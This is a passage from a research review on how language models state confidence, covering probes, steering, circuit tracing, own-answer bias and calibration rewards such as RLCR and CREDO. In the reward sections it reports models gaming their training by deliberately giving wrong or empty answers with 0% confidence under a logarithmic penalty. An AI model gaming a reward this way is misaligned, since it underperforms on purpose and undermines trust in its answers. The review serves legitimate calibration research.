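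The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few attempts would have done better to start with the highest-rated problems, but would probably still have failed on most of them.

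## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney and states 95% confidence. It may have learned the wrong fact, and nothing in its calculations points to the error. Or its calculations may contain some doubt that does not affect the number it writes, in which case a better way of reading the model could reveal that doubt. Lin and colleagues' embeddings of GPT-3's answers and Yax and colleagues' probes showed that internal states can help predict errors, but they did not show whether stated confidence draws on the same information.

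With an open model, researchers can examine the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Linear probes, like the one Lin and colleagues trained on embeddings, make their predictions from a weighted sum of these numbers. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to shift its output in a chosen direction. A causal intervention on a circuit, a small set of connected parts of the model, replaces or removes the activations of those parts to see if the output changes. Researchers need steering or a causal intervention to show that the model uses the information a probe detects.

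### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mainly in their pretrained versions. They took questions from MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MATH.

Each model answered every question 50 times. The researchers trained one probe to predict the share of these answers that were correct, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the second up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

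A probe's weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence comes from a failure to read out information the model already has.

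The right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random vectors in a space with this many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also compares steering vectors built by different methods and finds that some pairs had similar effects on behaviour even though their cosine similarity was within 0.04 of zero.

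Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. After they removed the accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% when they removed the confidence directions. This is better evidence that accuracy and confidence are represented separately, though the 72% result means they may overlap somewhat.

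The relationship also depends on the prompt. With a different method of finding the directions, the researchers got a similarity as high as +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this the reasoning contamination effect. But the model's written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, because the combined prompt asked for the rating first and the researchers took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

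### Steering stated confidence towards the probe's estimate

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 different prompts, some of which told the model to be extremely cautious. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Comparing a question only with itself keeps differences in difficulty out of the vector. They averaged the results over all questions and applied them like this:

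new activations = old activations + α × confidence vector

On MATH, Mistral's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with a steering strength (α) of −0.75, and 99.0% with a strength of 0.75. A steering vector built from MATH also worked well on the other question sets for Llama and Mistral, but it moved Qwen's confidence on MMLU only between about 58% and 69%.

A single strength would push every question the same way, so the full method chooses one for each question:

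1. The probe estimates, before the model answers, how often it will be right.
2. The researchers look up the α that produced that level of confidence on average in earlier tests.
3. They apply it while the model states its confidence in a separate prompt, and average 50 such statements.

The table shows the results on MATH. The average error is the mean gap between the confidence for a question and the share of 50 answers that were right.

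| Model | ECE: unsteered | ECE: steered | Average error: unsteered | Average error: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

The paper describes the fall in ECE as four- to sevenfold, but its figures range from 3.4-fold for Qwen to 10.6-fold for Mistral.

These gains show that the probe's estimates are useful and that steering can make a model state them, but not that the model could have reported them unaided. The steered model relays the probe's estimate, which a developer with access to the probe could display directly. The paper does not compare these two approaches. It also gives no score for a baseline that always states the same confidence, so part of the gain may come from correcting the model's overall level of confidence.

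*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found a similar gap between probe and statement in forecasting. A probe of an 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state a probe's figure themselves, so that users no longer need the probe.

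### The parts that raise confidence in wrong answers

Steering can change stated confidence without showing which parts of a model normally set it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues looked for those parts in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered factual questions and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced the wrong answer with the right one. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. To measure the change, they compared the scores the model gave to six high numbers, such as 90, with those it gave to six low ones, such as 10. They then traced which parts of the model accounted for the difference between the two conversations.

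Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In Qwen, nearly all the leading parts were MLP blocks in the last third of the layers. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle (in layers 13 and 14) and several MLP blocks from there to the last layer. The leading parts were largely the same across question sets.

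Three tests checked whether these parts cause high confidence:

- The researchers kept only the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000. These reproduced at least 70% of the effect.
- They removed those 3,000 connections and kept the rest. The preference for high numbers fell by 74% to 79%.
- They replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from the corrected conversation. Several early MLP blocks had no effect on their own, even though the tracing method had ranked them highly.

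The researchers then subtracted the average difference between the two conversations from the activations of the ten leading parts. The next table gives the ECE at the best subtraction strength they tried. It also shows Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its stated confidence using a curve fitted to answers marked right or wrong.

| Model and questions | Original | Best steering | Platt scaling |
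|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better in all four cases, so the steering results are more useful as evidence about causes than as a practical way to improve calibration. Stronger steering could also lower ECE while worsening the Brier score. For Llama on PopQA, the setting with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while a weaker setting had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. The stronger steering had probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

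A further experiment makes it less likely that these parts detect errors. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Zhao and colleagues replaced that answer with the right one ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"), and did the same for other questions. On average, their measure fell by 8.5 for right answers, 7.7 for plausible wrong ones and 8.7 for unrelated phrases. They conclude that the model is confident in its own answer rather than in the correct one.

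A false belief explains that result at least as well as unreported doubts do. A model that has learned that Feilden was an architect should give low confidence to all three substitutes. The experiment identifies parts that produce high confidence but gives no evidence that the model had information about its error. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence, so the models could sometimes recognize a right answer that they had failed to give. The ten leading parts in those cases were completely different.

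### Confidence stored just after the answer

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

The prompt shows a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose from ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In these models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so any confidence found in the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

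Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt also changed it, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, and confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations in one layer at only the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

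The researchers tested whether the line break stored a level of confidence or the content of the answer by copying its activations from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

They also blocked the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer. With a short prompt, this changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did, whereas blocking access to the line break changed it in about 21%. With the full prompt, blocking access to the line break alone had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens in between. The results support the idea that the model stores its confidence after the answer, but the partial recovery and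 the dependence on the prompt suggest that there are other routes.

To test whether the stored confidence was just a copy of the token probabilities, the researchers combined six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean and the minimum. These explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38.0%. In another analysis in the paper, which used differently tuned probes, those activations explained about 75% in total, so the exact share depends on the method.

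Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average token log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), although Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a richer evaluation of the answer.

Two follow-up studies differ on how much information the stored signal contains that the model does not report. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, probes of its activations at the line break predicted which ones it would reject with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. The best combination of outward signs, including stated confidence, reached 0.715. The activations therefore contained information about some of Gemma's errors that its stated confidence did not fully convey.

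In Gemma 4 31B, however, Kumaran found little extra information about correctness in the activations. A probe at the same position predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66, about as well as stated confidence and token probabilities did together. It predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much better, with an AUROC of 0.94.

### Higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

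Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format.

The researchers compared three setups: the pretrained model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with the chat format. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

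| Source of confidence | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Stated percentages | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrases | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Most of the increase comes from instruction tuning. The chat format adds a smaller amount on average, but its effect on stated percentages varies widely. It nearly doubled Llama 3.1 70B's ECE, from 0.214 to 0.414, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.649 to 0.513.

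The pretrained models were already badly calibrated when they stated percentages. Their ECE was above 0.25. Underconfidence alone could not produce an error that large, because only a quarter of the options they rated were right, so they must have been overconfident about some options. Overconfidence before tuning somewhat supports the idea that models imitate people, though tuning clearly makes them more overconfident.

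The researchers next placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. All six models stated more confidence when the answer was in their own turn. The table gives the difference in percentage points on MMLU, including a check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| | P(True) | Percentages | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

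The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is roughly the average for phrases. Individual results ranged from 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B with percentages) to 46.1 points (Qwen3 30B with phrases). The bias also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, with average differences for percentages of 10.1, 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The bias towards a model's "own" answer concerns how the prompt labels the answer, because the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would not have chosen. One prompt also used the words "your answer" where the other used "the answer". Zhao and colleagues also put their substitute answers in the model's turn, and confidence still fell sharply. Models therefore seem to favour both an answer labelled as theirs and the answer they would give.

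Moving an answer to the user's turn is an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.179 when confidence was stated as a percentage and by 0.261 when it was stated as a phrase. Even then, a model's confidence in a question's four options added up to an average of 135% to 243%, depending on the method, instead of 100%.

### Whether the model uses a signal that a probe can read

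Across the studies, a model's stated confidence is more closely related to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is correct, and researchers can change that confidence by intervening in the middle and later layers. The evidence is weaker for Miao and Ungar's broader claim that overconfidence is not caused by a lack of knowledge.

A signal that can be read from a model's activations may play no part in what the model writes. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected almost perfectly that a model was working from corrupted information, but they did not predict whether its final answer would be right.

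A probe may also detect that a question is hard without detecting anything specific to the model. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted a model's errors better than probes did. Like Ashuach and colleagues' results, this weakens the claim that a model has private knowledge of its errors.

Unreported doubt therefore probably explains some confident errors, such as those Gemma 3 rejected when asked to check them. It doesn't explain well the errors that a model makes consistently and defends. Better reporting could lower the stated confidence in errors of the first kind, but lowering it for the second kind would require new information or an outside check.

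It is also uncertain how far the internal findings apply to the largest models. Miao and Ungar used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and say that the separation may not hold at larger scales. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis on Qwen2.5 7B, also a small model, where steering lowered the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. The largest models that these studies intervened on are Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

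The outward behaviour has been easier to check at scale. GPT-5.2 showed the own-answer bias. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four question sets. Stated confidence followed commitment more closely than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Similar behaviour does not mean that the same circuits are responsible.

Written reasoning may make the mechanism harder to change. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues still transferred confidence from one question to another by copying the activations at the line break. But erasing those activations had no more effect than a control, probably because the model could recover the same information from its reasoning.

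## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Unlike steering, which changes a model's stated confidence while it runs, reinforcement learning can change the model itself. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each reply, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Scoring requires only checking whether each answer was right, so nobody has to construct confidence labels, as Lin and colleagues did from GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task.

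### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

Reasoning models usually learn from a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. The score also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the training does nothing to lower confidence that is too high.

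### Subtracting the Brier penalty

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

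reward = y − (q − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

One might worry that a model would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because 0% confidence in them is perfectly calibrated. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance p of being right, subtracting the expected Brier score derived earlier gives

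p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to report is again q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 30% chance has 0.09, and one that is certain to be wrong has 0. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

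RLCR still rewards a guess more than a deliberately wrong answer, since a guess with even a 5% chance of being right can earn slightly more than zero on average. But the model has to state 5% confidence to maximise that reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that RLCR's weight of 1 on the Brier penalty is the largest safe one. If the weight is doubled, an answer with a 25% chance of being right, stated with 25% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or −0.125. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns a reward of 0.

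### Why a logarithmic penalty can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it too makes honest confidence the best report for any given answer. But it can change which answer the model should give. If the model honestly states p, its expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has no penalty and scores 0, so it does better than an honest attempt with an even chance of being right. An honest attempt does better than this only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

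A larger bonus for right answers reduces the incentive to fail deliberately. With a bonus of 5 points instead of 1, deliberate failure increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 2%. No finite bonus removes the incentive, because the penalty for stating a tiny probability and then being right has no limit.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a small prediction game. Each of five options had a fixed but hidden probability. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or answer −1 with 0% confidence. The answer −1 was always wrong. With the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it soon answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all 0.

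The prompt mentioned the −1 option, which made the trick easy to find. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version showed no sign of the trick. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Tan and colleagues report that models sometimes learn to fail on selected questions in ordinary datasets too, when the reward allows it.

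Tan and colleagues also give a general test for rewards that already make honest confidence the best report. Such a reward is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to 0%. The Brier version passes because both answers earn 0 at 0% confidence, but the logarithmic version fails because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%.

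A reward can pass this test and still have an unlimited penalty for confident errors. One example gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over all confidence thresholds produces the same formula. At 0% confidence, the reward is 0 for both right and wrong answers. An unlimited penalty is therefore harmful only when it applies to right answers given with low confidence.

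### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed. They tested it on standard HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning.

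The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the answers from ordinary reinforcement learning are right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
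| Ordinary, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stated confidence between 90% and 100% for almost every HotpotQA answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as it would be if the model always stated 100%. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one point.

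The improvement in ranking is smaller. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while stating 62.1% for every answer would have scored about 0.235. The token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Their ECE was 0.36, but a simple rescaling might have corrected much of that calibration error on HotpotQA. The main comparison does not include one.

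On the other six sets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was less than half the ordinary model's but still large. The results also varied between sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every method got about 90% right, so the ordinary model looked well calibrated only because it always stated high confidence.

RLCR also lowered ECE on HotpotQA for two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore not typical.

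In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% on mathematics and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for ordinary training. The classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

The model's analyses of its uncertainty in mathematics were vague, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up. They took 500 of the model's own solutions and had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each. After this warm-up, RLCR's AUROC in mathematics rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

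Most of the drop in accuracy came from a formatting habit the model had learned in training on mathematics. The researchers first suspected that it had forgotten what it knew, but its replies showed that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### The effect of reasoning about uncertainty

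RLCR changes the reward and also requires the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each model trained on HotpotQA with and without the analysis.

| Training | Analysis in the reply | Average tokens on HotpotQA | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
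| Ordinary | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward made most of the difference. The analysis improved calibration a little further but more than doubled the length of the reply.

The analysis may add little information to what is already in the solution. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the solution was correct, using replies with and without the analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analysis, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well either way. A large enough model could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution alone.

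When a model trained with RLCR answers a question several times, its stated confidences can help choose the final answer. Weighting each reply's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, averaged over the seven sets.

A model trained with RLCR can also state inconsistent confidences when it answers the same question repeatedly. If it states 80% for Canberra in one reply and 70% for Sydney in another, its confidences add up to 150%, although only one city can be Australia's capital. On HotpotQA, RLCR's confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%. On other datasets the total was often higher, though closer to 100% than after ordinary training. The reward scores one reply at a time, so it never directly penalizes inconsistency between replies.

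### Rewards for confidence alone

Earlier methods rewarded accurate confidence but not correct answers. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first trained a model on summaries of how its sampled lines of reasoning disagreed, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; first released with Paul Stangel as lead author) used a logarithmic reward. It avoided the incentive to answer badly by generating each answer first and training only the confidence that followed. It also limited how extreme the confidence could be, so that the penalty stayed finite.

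Damani and colleagues adapted this approach to reasoning, using the Brier score. When they trained the whole reply, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they trained only the analysis and confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already made their starting model almost uniformly certain, which may explain the low AUROC.

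Other work deals with the reward models used in RLHF, which tend to score replies higher when they state high confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested two methods of correcting this bias on TriviaQA. The ECEs were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 they got by asking Llama 3 8B for its confidence without further training.

Longer texts contain many claims, so a single confidence for the whole reply gives little information about each one. *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. A 2026 method has the model state a confidence for each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

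### Accuracy lost in later tests

According to RLCR's theorem, the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find that model. Three studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning: *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee), *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues), and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

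| Study | Model and subject | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| *On the Pitfalls* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |

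RLCR lost accuracy in four of the five comparisons, usually by two or three points. One possible reason is that a right answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence, q. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, it gets little extra reward for answering them correctly.

Lee and Lee try to recover the lost accuracy and reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state one confidence in its reasoning (r) and another in its answer (q). It then subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

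- for a right answer, a multiple of (q − r)²
- for a wrong answer, a multiple of r²

With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reached 56.5% accuracy in mathematics, almost as high as with ordinary training. On six datasets from other subjects, it lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. So the model's general level of confidence improved, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC improved both measures, lowering ECE from 0.22 to 0.17 and raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69.

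As a side effect, the extra penalties mean the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. If both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model does best by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Lowering stated confidence helps when a model is overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar subjects, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

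### Learning only from confidences the model already states

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before such training, fewer than 5% of replies from three open models stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

Suppose a model writes "40%" in one reply out of a thousand. If it gives 32 replies to each question, as in Damani and colleagues' training, about 97% of questions will produce no reply with that figure. The training then has nothing to reward, even where 40% would be exactly right. The paper expresses this as

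push towards a value = probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

A value that the model almost never writes gets almost no push, however good it would be.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that AUROC did not rise during training. On its mathematics test sets, however, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Starting with a narrow range of confidence evidently slows learning but does not prevent it.

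The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. It uses the paper's mixed and evenly balanced labels, described earlier. The model learns confidence from all its sampled replies but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to express low confidence in wrong answers without learning to imitate them.

The next table gives ECE for Qwen3-8B. DCPO is a method that rewards the answer and the confidence separately.

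| Method | Mathematics: without CalibSFT | Mathematics: with CalibSFT | Other subjects: without | Other subjects: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.469 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |

CalibSFT improved all three reinforcement learning methods and two others in the study, without lowering their average accuracy. On its own, it was about as well calibrated as RLCR in mathematics and better calibrated on other subjects. But on those other subjects it was worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with RLCR's 0.69. The supervised stage mainly corrected the level of confidence, and reinforcement learning added most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects.

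### The missing low-confidence examples for Gemma 3 4B

Supervised training fails in a similar way if it has no examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence by training it on its own repeated answers. He preregistered the plan, including the results that would make him stop.

The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Each question's confidence label depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. This filter removed nearly all the low labels.

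The experiment failed under its registered rules. On 1,000 new questions, the model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 after training, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The trained model stated near-maximum confidence in 98.4% of its replies.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions and retrained the model, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the labels shuffled, scored 0.501, so the correct labels were responsible for the improvement. The retrained model's score was also higher than the 0.701 achieved by a measure of uncertainty computed from the model's token probabilities.

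The rescued model stated only two confidences, 5% and 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy on TriviaQA remained low, at 49.7%. The result needs a fresh test because it comes from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli made the change after seeing the failure.

The paper describes the method as compressing self-consistency into a single reply, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. But that signal is the number of correct answers, which requires the answer key, whereas self-consistency measures only how often the samples agree. Training on these labels taught Gemma its success rate on each question, which is more useful than consistency but cannot be computed from the samples alone.

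### Reading confidence from two reserved tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that writing confidence as a number is part of the problem. If a model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half for the same question and answer, the variation around the 70% average adds 0.01 to its mean squared error without conveying any information. A model can avoid this error by always writing the same figure for the same question and answer, but in practice models settle on a few figures for all answers.

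After RLCR, a user who wanted to accept only answers above some confidence had 15 possible thresholds to choose from in mathematics and 12 in programming. Fan and colleagues' alternative, CREDO, offered 372 and 932. It adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

confidence = Pr(high) ÷ (Pr(high) + Pr(low))

This figure varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error, without first needing the model to write a better number. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome was far from the stated confidence.

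The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in mathematics, each from one training run. The separate predictor is a small component added to the ordinary model and trained to predict whether the model's answers are right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| RLCR, averaging over possible digits | 68.2% | 0.164 | 0.855 |
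| Ordinary, with separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

CREDO did best on all three measures. The randomness of written numbers is unlikely to explain most of RLCR's error, because replacing each number with an average over the digits the model might have written (third row) improved ranking only slightly and barely changed ECE. The two reserved tokens did not help by themselves. ECE rose to 0.262 when the researchers trained them only through the reward. Direct training on right and wrong answers seems to matter most, and the separate predictor got much of the same benefit from it.

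CREDO's confidence comes from token probabilities rather than from a statement by the model, which makes it closer to the indirect logit that Lin and colleagues trained in 2022. A user can see it only if the software has access to those probabilities and displays the result.
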